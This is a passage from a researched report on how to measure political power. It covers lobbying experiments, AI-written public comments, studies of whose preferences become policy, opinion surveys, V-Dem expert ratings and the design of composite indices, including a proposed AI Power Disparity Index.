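Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. A chief of staff or member of Congress met eight of the 64 groups of donors and three of the 127 groups of constituents. These numbers are small, but such a large gap in access to senior officials would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The emails were a weak test because they didn't mention a gift to the member concerned. A donor who hands over a large check in person probably gets a stronger response.

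The experiment shows much less about policy. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. In Dahl's terms, being known as a donor had an M of about 0.10 for meeting a top official, but its M for the bill is unknown.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether contact from lobbyists changes legislators' positions. In four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about bills on veterans or education. In the first, a veterans' advocate met legislators in their offices, and the researchers recorded which legislators then cosponsored each bill. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent research or economic forecasts, mainly by email, and the researchers counted the legislators who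 publicly backed the programs on Twitter.

Lobbying had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills that the advocate briefed them on and 16.3 percent of the bills in the control group. Public support on Twitter was slightly lower among lobbied legislators in two of the experiments, and in the fourth nobody in either group tweeted.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of lobbyists, because the same information seemed to work when a legislative staffer presented it. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The cosponsorship rate was 26.7 percent when the staffer gave the briefing, but the staffer had, by chance, been assigned more of the popular bills. After the researchers corrected for this, the estimated effect fell to 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect.

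The null results are stronger evidence about what these lobbyists did than about lobbying in general. Most of the bills were already written, and Camp and colleagues say that lobbying may matter more when legislators are drafting a bill or deciding whether to consider it. The second experiment also had to leave out a handful of party leaders, presumably the people the lobbyist thought most worth persuading, because he insisted on contacting all of them. An earlier experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues found an effect when lobbyists talked to legislative staff over dinner, but not when they talked in the capitol.

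These findings are compatible. Money can get a group a meeting with a senior official without changing that official's mind. Much lobbying isn't meant to change minds, since groups spend a lot of their time helping officials who already agree with them. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, found a related pattern across four policy areas, in which groups tend to lobby legislators whose districts already lean toward the group's position. A legislator who votes with a lobbyist may therefore be following the voters. As a measure of power over society's direction, money is better evidence of who gets heard and who can defend an existing advantage than of who wins a new policy dispute.

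### Letters and comments written by AI

Individuals who can't afford a lobbyist can still write to a legislator or comment on a draft rule. Officials have treated the number of letters as a rough measure of public feeling because each one took effort to write, but AI removes most of that effort.

In an early test of whether legislators would notice AI-written mail, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators in 2020. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model of that time, wrote the others. The reply rate, published in 2023, was less than 2 percentage points lower for the AI's emails. A reply shows that the office spent time on an email, but it doesn't prove that the legislator believed it or cared about it. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did.

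In June 2025, Southern California's air quality agency was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report, found that more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The agency usually gets only a few comments on an item. Its board rejected the plan by seven votes to five.

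The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were typical, anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent of the comments could be genuine, which would mean 1,000 to 17,000 people sent one. Nobody has established how CiviClick used AI in the campaign. The consultant who ran the campaign said it had helped real constituents express their concerns.

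Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. That is plausible given the two-vote margin. But about 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge such rules in court. In March 2026, state legislators called for an investigation into who was behind the comments, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

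The problem extends to federal rules. Oliver's *The IRS Can't Tell Who's Real Anymore* describes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. According to the report, a growing share of comments on proposed tax regulations comes from AI, and the IRS has no reliable way to identify them. A 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give every agency a year from enactment to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

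In 2017, before generative AI was widely used, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, of which some 18 million were fake. At that time, officials could spot many organized campaigns because thousands of letters had the same wording, and could count each campaign's letters as one. AI can word every letter differently, so that check no longer works.

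An AI-written comment can be genuine participation. Someone who writes poorly, and might otherwise have stayed silent, may ask an AI system to draft a letter, then read it and send it because it expresses their view. The comment is genuine if a real person knew about it and agreed with it, but readers can't tell this from the text.

Counts of citizen participation overstate individuals' role when organizations pay for comments in individuals' names. If an agency receives 900 comments from people and 100 from organizations, individuals account for 90 percent. If a company then pays for 9,000 letters in the names of people who never saw them, individuals appear to account for 99 percent, although the company paid for most of the comments. The payment may not appear in the federal lobbying register, since the legal definition of lobbying excludes mobilizing citizens. An agency could correct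 the count by contacting a random sample of the named writers and asking whether they approved the message and who had approached them. With about 400 answers, it could estimate the genuine share to within 5 percentage points, provided that most of the people contacted replied.

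## Statistical studies of whose preferences become policy

Studies of lobbying mostly compare organizations with one another. To compare organizations with the public, researchers can record what each wanted on many issues, check what the government did, and estimate how much each group's wishes changed the odds of government action. Among measures that cover a whole country, this is the closest to Dahl's M. The best-known such study is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014).

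### How Gilens and Page matched opinion to policy

Martin Gilens and a team of assistants collected questions asked in US national surveys between 1981 and 2002 about whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. They excluded questions about constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings and changes the government made only in part, which left 1,779 questions. For each, they searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether the change happened within four years.

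Different surveys use different income brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve to the answers to each question and used it to estimate support at fixed points in the income distribution. Support at the median, a household income of about $51,000 in 2012, represents the views of the average citizen, and support at the 90th percentile, about $146,000, represents those of the economic elite.

For organizations, Gilens started with *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. The final list had business groups, such as the Chamber of Commerce, and mass-membership groups, such as unions and the retirees' organization AARP. The team judged where each group stood on each issue, counting mild support or opposition as half. If $F$ is the number in favour and $O$ the number opposed, the groups' net alignment is

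$$G = \ln(F+1) - \ln(O+1)$$

The logarithms make the first few groups count most. With none opposed, five groups in favour give a score of 1.79 and ten give only 2.40.

With $C$ for average citizens' support and $E$ for affluent citizens' support, the regression is

$$\Pr(\text{change}) = \alpha + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 E + \beta_3 G$$

Each $\beta$ estimates how much the chance of a policy change rises when one group's support goes from its lowest to its highest level in the data and the other two groups' support stays the same. Gilens and Page also estimated each group's effect without controlling for the other two.

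| | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have almost no influence once the model includes the other two groups, although they seem to have plenty when considered alone. If the other groups are neutral, the model gives a policy change an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent citizens favour it, and a 45 percent chance when four in five do. For average citizens, the chance stays near 30 percent however many of them favour the change.

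When Gilens and Page split the interest groups by type, the coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups. The gap arises because about twice as many business groups take part in a typical issue. They found that individual groups of the two types were about equally influential.

### What a near-zero coefficient means

The figure of 0.03 means that among proposals with the same support from affluent citizens and interest groups, the ones average citizens liked passed about as often as the ones they disliked. It doesn't mean that average citizens usually lost. If the government always did what affluent citizens wanted, and average citizens happened to agree with them, average citizens would always get what they wanted too.

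| Proposal | Average citizens | Affluent citizens | Result | If average citizens had switched sides | If affluent citizens had switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a pesticide | For | For | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Raise the fuel tax | Against | Against | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Build a rail line | For | For | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Cut school funding | Against | Against | Fails | Fails | Passes |

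Both groups get the policy they want in all four cases. But the results would have been the same whatever average citizens wanted, so their M is 0, while the affluent have an M of 1. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence".

The near-zero coefficient also leaves out any influence that average citizens have through organizations. If AARP's members persuade it to oppose a benefit cut and Congress backs down, that counts as interest-group influence in the model. The coefficient's standard error is 0.08, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level the true value could be as high as about 0.19.

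People who get the policies they want may not care who caused them, but if they have no influence themselves, they depend on their views continuing to match those of whoever does. Interest groups' positions are almost uncorrelated with average citizens' views (0.04), and business groups' positions are slightly negatively correlated with them (−0.10). If influence moved from affluent citizens to business groups, average citizens would get their way less often, even though they had no influence before the change.

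### Why the two groups of citizens are hard to separate

Average and affluent citizens agree so often that their separate effects on policy are hard to estimate. Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. An ordinary regression gave results that Gilens and Page considered implausible. They attributed this to shared survey error, since an oddly worded question can push both groups' answers in the same direction and make their views look more alike than they are. By comparing similar questions from the same year, they estimated that such error accounted for 17 percent of the shared variation, and correcting for it lowered the correlation to 0.78.

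In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Peter Enns (2026) found that the famous coefficients change a lot with the amount of shared error assumed in this correction. He argues that the original estimate is almost certainly too high.

Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, made a different argument, that the method could easily miss real influence. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the estimate was still near zero in more than 20 percent of trials. But his program kept only about one in twenty of the data sets it generated, and it tended to keep those in which average citizens' views had an unusually weak link to policy. It also converted the outcomes to yes or no, which shrank all the coefficients. Without these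 two steps, less than 1 percent of the estimates are near zero. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against Gilens and Page.

Bashir's point that the model explains little is stronger. The model's R-squared is 0.074, so the three groups' positions account for about 7 percent of the variation in which proposals became policy. Even when neither average nor affluent citizens favoured a change, it happened 23 percent of the time. A low R-squared is compatible with real influence, because a rise from 18 to 45 percent in a proposal's chance of adoption is large and still leaves most individual results unpredictable. But anyone who converts the coefficients into shares of power has to accept that the three groups' positions leave more than nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

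In earlier work, Gilens had reached a similar conclusion by looking only at proposals where two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On the 723 proposals where the affluent and the poor (people at the 10th income percentile) differed this much, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

Enns argues that this method produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Suppose that among proposals more popular with the affluent than with the poor, the chance of adoption rises from 30 to 40 percent as support among the poor rises from 20 to 40 percent. Among proposals more popular with the poor, the chance rises from 25 to 35 percent as support among the poor rises from 60 to 80 percent. More support from the poor raises the chance of adoption in both groups, but a straight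 line fitted to all four points is flat, so the poor seem to have no influence.

When Enns allowed for the difference between the two kinds of proposal, the coefficients were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He doesn't claim this proves equal influence. In artificial data where officials listened only to the affluent, his corrected method still gave both groups a coefficient of about 0.3. He concludes that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show which income group officials follow.

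The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes the political picture in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026). Proposals were still more likely to pass when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. Enns replied that this pattern may not be an advantage for the affluent. His article gives the example of a proposed cut to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, which 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported in 1986. Under this pattern, the cut has a better chance of passing because the affluent disliked it less than the poor did, even though more than 80 percent of the affluent didn't want it. Another actor, such as an industry or a few billionaires, may have been behind such proposals.

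None of these results covers the very rich. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile. Gilens and Page defend using the 90th percentile to represent the very rich with a 2011 survey, in which the views of the top 2 percent had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But the survey's top 2 percent included just 76 people, and billionaires are a tiny fraction of the top 2 percent.

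### Who wins when they disagree

Another approach is to count who won each disagreement instead of using a regression. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of middle-income and affluent citizens agreed on 89.6 percent of Gilens's proposals. On the other 185, affluent citizens got their way 98 times and middle-income citizens 87 times, a split of 53 to 47 percent that could easily be due to chance.

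Despite that near tie, the affluent had a small advantage. Only 60 of the 185 proposals passed, so whichever group opposed a change was more likely to win, and the middle opposed the change in 107 cases. If proposals had passed at the same rate whoever backed them, the affluent would have won about 87 times and the middle about 98, the reverse of what happened. Proposals that only the affluent favoured passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those that only the middle favoured.

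Branham and colleagues describe the gap in wins as one extra bill for the affluent every other year. Some of the affluent's wins did not push policy to the right, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, which most middle-income citizens opposed. There were fewer than 185 separate disputes, because pollsters often ask about the same policy more than once. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement in the data, each of which counts as another win for the affluent.

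Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that two groups can want much the same from government even when their levels of support for each policy differ. Suppose 72 percent of middle-income citizens want more school funding and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, while the figures for the affluent are 60 and 40 percent. The gap is 12 points on both issues, but a government that can do only one would choose school funding whichever group it followed. In Gilens's data, the two groups' support has a correlation of 0.68 even on proposals where they differ by more than 10 points. Enns estimated that if policy had followed the middle instead of the affluent, the predicted chance of adoption would have changed by more than the margin of error for only about 6 percent of all proposals.

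Gilens disputed this in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015). According to Enns's rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Gilens found that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered that this result came from 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Those outcomes could still matter a great deal if they include major tax or trade laws, which a count that treats every proposal equally does not show.

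The two sides partly answer different questions. Enns, and Branham and colleagues, show that average citizens got what they wanted nearly as often as the affluent did, which is good evidence against the popular claim that average citizens always lose. But as the invented example shows, often getting what they wanted can't establish that average citizens caused the results.

Party may divide the public more than income does. Enns found a correlation of only 0.43 between strong Democrats' and strong Republicans' support for proposals from 1999 to 2002. Over the following years, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, the coefficient was 0.79 for strong Republicans and 0.10 for strong Democrats. A change of government could presumably reverse this gap, so it is a different kind of inequality from one based on wealth.

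### Individuals compared with organizations

The dispute about income matters less for comparing people with organizations, because the positions of citizens and interest groups are almost unrelated and a regression can separate their effects. Gilens and Page also report coefficients in standard deviations, which puts the groups on a common scale. The coefficients are 0.01 for average citizens, 0.21 for affluent citizens and 0.16 for interest groups. If average and affluent citizens both became more favourable to a policy by one standard deviation, the combined effect would be 0.22, somewhat more than the effect of the same shift among interest groups.

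Enns ran a similar comparison with the public as a single group. With each variable scaled to run from its lowest to its highest value, the coefficient was 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups. When he separated business groups from mass-membership groups, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups.

Dividing these pairs gives individuals 58 percent of the combined effect in Gilens and Page's model and 53 percent in Enns's. These are among the few estimates that compare individuals and organizations directly, but they are not reliable measures of how much power over society's direction each holds. The models include only 43 interest groups out of thousands, so they probably understate organizations' influence. They also leave out the preferences of ministries, the military and the parties themselves. And because rich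 people's views are so similar to everyone else's, the public's score can't distinguish the influence of millions of people from that of a few thousand rich ones.

### Evidence from other democracies

If private campaign money explains why policy favors the affluent, their advantage should be smaller in countries where campaigns depend on it less. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer tested this in Germany, where parties receive substantial public funding. In *Not Just Money* (2021), they reported that German policy also followed the views of better-off groups more closely. Wouter Schakel found unequal responsiveness in the Netherlands, and Ruben Mathisen found it in Norway. Money may still matter in these countries, but so could the backgrounds of politicians, who are mostly well-educated professionals.

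Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell's *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) compared dozens of countries and found a smaller gap, with policy matching the preferences of the rich only slightly more often than those of the poor. Like the count of 185 disagreements, this comparison measures how often people got what they wanted, so it can't show whose views officials followed. In a 2020 study of taxes and spending in rich democracies, Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen argued that the middle class largely gets the policies it wants.

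Some of the gap between these findings may come from method. Enns names the Dutch and Norwegian studies among those that use the 10-point rule, which exposes them to Simpson's paradox. Others, including Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro's work on Spain, use the difference between two groups' support as a variable. If that difference is the only measure of opinion in the model, the equation is

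$$\Pr(\text{change}) = \alpha + \beta(E - C)$$

An extra point of support from the affluent then adds $\beta$, and an extra point from average citizens must subtract exactly $\beta$. One group's gain is therefore the other's loss by assumption, whatever the data. Adding the level of support to the model removes that assumption, but the result is equivalent to the original regression and has the same problem of correlated preferences.

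The comparative studies make it unlikely that unequal responsiveness is limited to the United States. They don't provide a reliable ranking of countries, because pollsters ask about different issues in different countries and researchers have used different methods.

### Whether the design could track a shift toward AI

A measure like this would be slow to register change. Researchers have to wait up to four years to learn whether a proposal passed, so they could not finish scoring questions asked in 2026 until 2030. They also need many questions, and Gilens's data contain about 81 a year. The standard error was 0.08 with 22 years of questions and would be about 0.19 with four. Researchers could be confident that a coefficient had changed between one four-year period and the next only if it moved by about 0.5, which is roughly the whole effect of interest groups.

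Pollsters also choose the issues, and they favour prominent ones. AI may have more effect on obscure decisions that no national survey covers, such as how a benefits office interprets a rule. Votes on ballot measures are a partial alternative to surveys. Enns describes a study by Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. The study found no evidence that poorer people were less well represented. Using real votes avoids the quirks of survey wording, but campaigners and legislators still choose which issues reach the ballot.

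The design also treats people's preferences as given. If an AI company's chatbot persuaded 10 percent of the public to support a law and Congress then passed it, the law would count as evidence of the public's influence. Gilens and Page acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about the power to shape preferences. Researchers could partly correct for this by interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording which AI systems they use, to separate opinions people already held from those that changed after contact with AI.

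Adding AI developers to the regression would be fairly easy. Researchers could record each company's public position on every proposal, as Gilens's team did for other lobbies, and give the companies a separate score. It would be harder to separate the developers' influence from that of chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, who often want the same things. Researchers would learn most from issues that split the industry, such as state AI laws that some developers support and others oppose.

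To study whether AI systems' own recommendations become policy, researchers would need a new kind of record. Before each decision, they could put the survey question to the models that officials use and save the answers, since companies replace their models every few months. They would also have to find out whether officials had asked the models for advice on the subject, because a recommendation that nobody read can't have influenced anyone, even if it matches the final decision.

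Simply adding these recommendations to the regression could be badly misleading. If a government's AI system read the polls and recommended whatever most people wanted, and ministers always accepted the recommendation, the public would be in full control. But the regression would attribute all the influence to the AI system and give the public a coefficient of zero, because the recommendation already reflects the public's wishes. Gilens and Page identify the same problem in Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying, which controlled for officials' positions even though lobbyists may have influenced those positions.

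Researchers can get around this when an update reverses an AI system's advice on an issue while public opinion stays the same. Suppose officials adopted 30 percent of proposals of a certain kind when the old model advised against them, and 50 percent after the new model began to recommend them. If similar offices that kept the old model stayed at 30 percent, the advice had an M of about 0.2. Researchers could also test cases where public opinion changes and the model stays the same, to see whether people still influence the decisions.

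## Surveys, expert ratings and composite indices

Regressions on past policy take years to update and cover only the issues that pollsters asked about. Researchers can work faster and cover more by asking people how much influence they have, or by asking experts to rate a whole political system. But the answers are opinions about power, and they can be very inaccurate.

### What people say about their own influence

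In late 2025, the OECD asked people in 33 of its member countries, not including the United States, how far the political system allows "people like you" to have a say in what the government does. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that, on average, 31 percent were confident that it does and 52 percent were not. Switzerland was the only country where a majority (65 percent) felt they had a say. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) shows that the confident share across 19 countries barely changed over time, at 31 percent in 2021 and 2023 and 32 percent in 2025.

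In the same survey, 68 percent said that voting in elections has a moderate or significant influence on what government does, including 40 percent who said the influence is significant. The OECD concludes that voting is no longer enough to make people feel heard. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since someone who thinks voting has moderate influence could still give the system 4 out of 10. When asked what stops them from having a say, 40 percent answered that elected officials don't care what people like them want. About half as many blamed a lack of time or money.

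Two other survey questions come close to comparing people with companies. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that 39 percent thought their government would probably change a policy that most people opposed, while 41 percent thought it probably wouldn't. When asked about a corporation demanding a policy that could harm society, 32 percent expected the government to refuse and 41 percent expected it to give in. So respondents were about evenly divided on whether majority opposition would change a policy, and leaned toward thinking that a corporation's demand would. But these are guesses about hypothetical cases, and few respondents could know how often governments give in to either.

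The longest American series goes back to 1952. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) combines two questions from the American National Election Studies, on whether people have a say in government and whether officials care what they think. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score fell from 68 in the first year to 47 in 2000 and 22 in 2024.

Some of the earlier decline may come from a change in the answer options. According to *I don't make the rules, part 2* (2021), a blog post on the first of these questions, interviewers added "neither agree nor disagree" in 1988. Suppose 68 of 100 people answer that they have a say and score 100, while the other 32 score 0, giving an average of 68. If 20 of the first group and 4 of the second pick a new neutral answer worth 50, the average falls to 60, although nobody has changed their mind. The new option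 can't explain the fall since 2000, because it was available throughout that period.

The response rate for face-to-face interviews also fell, from 70 percent in 1976 to 33 percent in 2024. If people who feel powerless are the least likely to answer, the true score is lower than 22.

### Why felt and actual influence diverge

Other surveys measure how much control people feel they have over their own lives. The World Values Survey has asked people since the early 1980s to rate their freedom of choice and control from 1 to 10, according to IHSN's data catalogue entry for *World Values Survey 1981-1984, Wave 1* (2021). The polling company Gallup asks whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In the median country, 82 percent said yes in 2025, up from 71 percent two decades earlier, according to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their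 Freedom in Life* (2026).

Over the same two decades, the research group Freedom House recorded a steady decline in political rights and civil liberties. More than 90 percent of people in Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates were satisfied with their freedom, although both countries have very low Freedom House scores. Greece scores well, but only 48 percent of Greeks were satisfied. Gallup suggests several reasons for the mismatch. Its question is more about daily life than political rights, people in repressive countries may feel pressure to answer positively, and those who struggle to pay their bills tend to feel less free wherever they live.

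Small differences in wording can greatly affect survey results on personal agency. The Archbridge Institute found that 90 percent of Americans have an overall sense of personal agency. Malek Ash reports in *Opportunity Thrives Where Communities Are Strong* that one in three Americans in a 2026 Gallup survey felt that circumstances beyond their control mostly dictated their lives. If both figures are right, at least 23 percent of Americans hold both views.

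People can overestimate their influence. If a council holds a consultation after privately deciding the matter, residents may feel heard even though nothing they said could have changed the result. Covert persuasion by a chatbot could have the same effect on a larger scale, because people who adopt its owner's views will see those views become policy and feel that the system works for them.

They can also underestimate it. Across the OECD countries, 38 percent of people who supported a governing party felt they had a say, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. Officials count each ballot equally whoever wins, so the gap probably reflects the election result more than any difference in voting power, though governments may also listen more to their own supporters. Answers also seem to reflect general feelings about government. Among people who felt they had a say, 69 percent trusted the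 national government, compared with 22 percent of those who felt they had no say.

In 1952, most Black citizens in the South could not vote. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave millions of them real political power, yet Americans on average kept feeling less influential. Druckman and colleagues found that Black Americans used to feel less influential than white Americans, but that this gap no longer appears in the most recent data.

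These surveys would show a shift toward AI-mediated institutions only if people noticed it, but a job applicant rejected by software may get the same letter as one rejected by a manager. AI can also distort the surveys themselves. Druckman and colleagues cite Sean Westwood's 2025 finding that a fairly basic AI bot can pass nearly all the usual checks on who is answering an online survey. The OECD's data are a particular concern because most countries used online samples filled by quota, according to its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). Face-to-face interviews largely avoid the problem but cost much more.

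### How V-Dem turns expert answers into scores

Experts may notice changes that the public misses. The largest expert-rating project is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It has drawn on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate over 600 features of political systems, with data going back to 1789 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*).

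For questions of judgment, V-Dem usually tries to get at least five experts per country, who choose answers from a short scale such as 0 to 4. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem doesn't just average their answers. Suppose one expert gives a country's press freedom a 2 and another gives it a 3. If the first expert also gives lower scores than colleagues do to other countries, or to short descriptions of imaginary ones, V-Dem's statistical model treats this expert's 2 as roughly equal to the other's 3. The model also gives less weight to experts whose answers are erratic, and it produces a range of uncertainty for each score. It is much better at correcting for differences between experts than for a mistake they all share.

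A few of V-Dem's questions concern wealthy or organized interests. One is whether political power depends on wealth, with answers that range from a virtual monopoly for the wealthy to no advantage. Others are whether policymakers routinely consult major civil society organizations, and which groups, such as business elites or the military, a regime relies on to stay in power. None covers how power is divided between individuals and organizations. The wealth question compares individuals with one another, and V-Dem leaves it out of its headline measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, so the rich could gain a lot of power without directly changing a country's score.

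That index covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. Nord and colleagues found that 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 percent in 2005. They classified 44 countries as becoming more autocratic and 18 as becoming more democratic. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in a single year, while its scores for elections held steady. Whether individuals gained from this depends on the attribution rule, as in the Nvidia case. Under personal causation, one person gained power that Congress lost, whereas under a rule of capacity, power only moved from one part of the state to another.

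The size of the global decline in democracy depends heavily on how countries are weighted, even when the country scores stay the same. If every country counts equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, 10 percent below its peak. If countries are weighted by territory, it is back to its 1989 level, and if they are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, 30 percent below its peak. If they are weighted by economic output, democracy is at its lowest level in over 50 years.

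In *The problem of assessing democratic decline*, the economist Kaushik Basu raises an objection that no choice of weights would resolve. If a powerful democracy began to violate the rights of people in other countries, every national score could stay the same even though many people had lost control over their lives.

### Expert ratings or observable facts

Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become more pessimistic about democracy while democracy itself changed little. They looked at facts that can be established with little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders get around term limits, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They couldn't rule out that governments had become less democratic in subtler ways that only experts would notice.

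Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that such observable facts cover too little of democracy. For example, a ruler can bully judges and buy up newspapers while still holding elections on schedule. The researchers also found little evidence that bias among the experts explained the decline in democracy scores. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Daniel Weitzel and colleagues tried a compromise by training a statistical model to predict the existing scores from observable facts alone. The predicted scores fell, but later and less steeply than some of the originals.

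This makes a modest decline before the mid-2020s more credible than a dramatic one. These studies came out before the sharp US drop of 2025, so they can't show how much of that drop is real.

Global totals based on expert ratings can depend heavily on how one country is classified. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), updated in April 2026, uses V-Dem's ratings to show that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure excludes India's 1.4 billion people, but a rival dataset, the Lexical Index, still classifies India as a democracy. Counting India as a democracy and changing nothing else would raise the 2025 total to about 3.6 billion.

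### How to build a composite index

V-Dem's headline score is a composite index, meaning that it combines several indicators into one number. The standard handbook on building these indices, published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2008, lists ten steps. The most important here are choosing the indicators, scaling them, weighting them, combining them and testing the result.

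Suppose an analyst wants to compare the power of individuals in two invented countries, Arden and Belmar. The analyst chooses three indicators: individuals' share of the votes cast at company meetings, the proportion of people who feel they have a say in government, and the chance that majority opposition stops a policy. The raw figures have different ranges, so the analyst puts each on a scale from 0 to 100:

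$$z = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x$ is a country's raw figure, and the minimum and maximum come from all the countries in the index. If individuals cast 28 percent of company votes in Arden, and the figures elsewhere range from 4 to 34 percent, Arden scores 80. Belmar, at 13 percent, scores 30. A country's index value is the weighted average of its scaled scores.

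| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Company votes | 80 | 30 |
| Feeling of having a say | 40 | 60 |
| Majority can stop a policy | 30 | 70 |
| **Index with equal weights** | **50** | **53.3** |
| **Index with half the weight on company votes** | **57.5** | **47.5** |

Belmar leads with equal weights. If the analyst gives company votes half the weight and splits the rest evenly, Arden leads by 10 points.

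The scaling can also reverse the order. Suppose a new country where individuals cast 64 percent of company votes joins the index. The maximum rises from 34 to 64 percent, so Arden's score for company votes falls to 40 and Belmar's to 15. With half the weight still on company votes, Belmar now leads Arden by 40 points to 37.5, although nothing has changed in either country.

In a sensitivity test with the original scaling, Arden leads whenever company votes get more than 37.5 percent of the weight. If reasonable people might choose any weight from 20 to 60 percent, the data don't establish which of the two countries ranks higher.

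Adding up scores also lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index limits this by averaging two figures, a weighted sum of its five components and their product. A country with 0.8 on every component scores about 0.56. If its score for freedom of expression fell to 0.2, the weighted sum would drop by only 19 percent, from 0.8 to 0.65, but the index would drop by 35 percent, to 0.37. That seems right for democracy, since free elections matter much less when nobody can criticize the government.

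### The AI Power Disparity Index

In 2025, five researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to track how AI changes the balance of power between groups. Building on Dahl's work, they described one actor's power over another in four main dimensions. These are the resources an actor can draw on (bases), the ways it uses them (means), which of the other actor's choices it can affect (scope), and how far it changes the probability of each choice (degree, which is Dahl's M). The full design adds the cost of exerting influence and the cost to the other side of complying or refusing.

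For example, a cloud company might have spare computing power (a base) and offer it free to a university (the means) for research on certain topics (the scope). If the offer raises the chance that a laboratory picks one of those topics from 0.2 to 0.5, the degree is 0.3.

The bases of power are by far the easiest dimension to measure. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nobody publishes comparable figures for the degree of power, so an index built from available data would mostly measure resources.

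The proposal has four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships and, with six dimensions, 72 entries. Civil society includes both the general public and nongovernmental organizations, so the index would need another category before it could be used to compare individuals with organizations.

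The designers recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organizers summarize the answers and ask again, until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity matters because a campaigner might hesitate to contradict a technology executive in person. But the executive also has an interest in which indicators the panel picks, and the experts can still reach a stable consensus that is wrong.

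The index is still a design. It has no final list of indicators, no weights and no scores, and none seem to have appeared by December 2026.

### AI as a fourth actor

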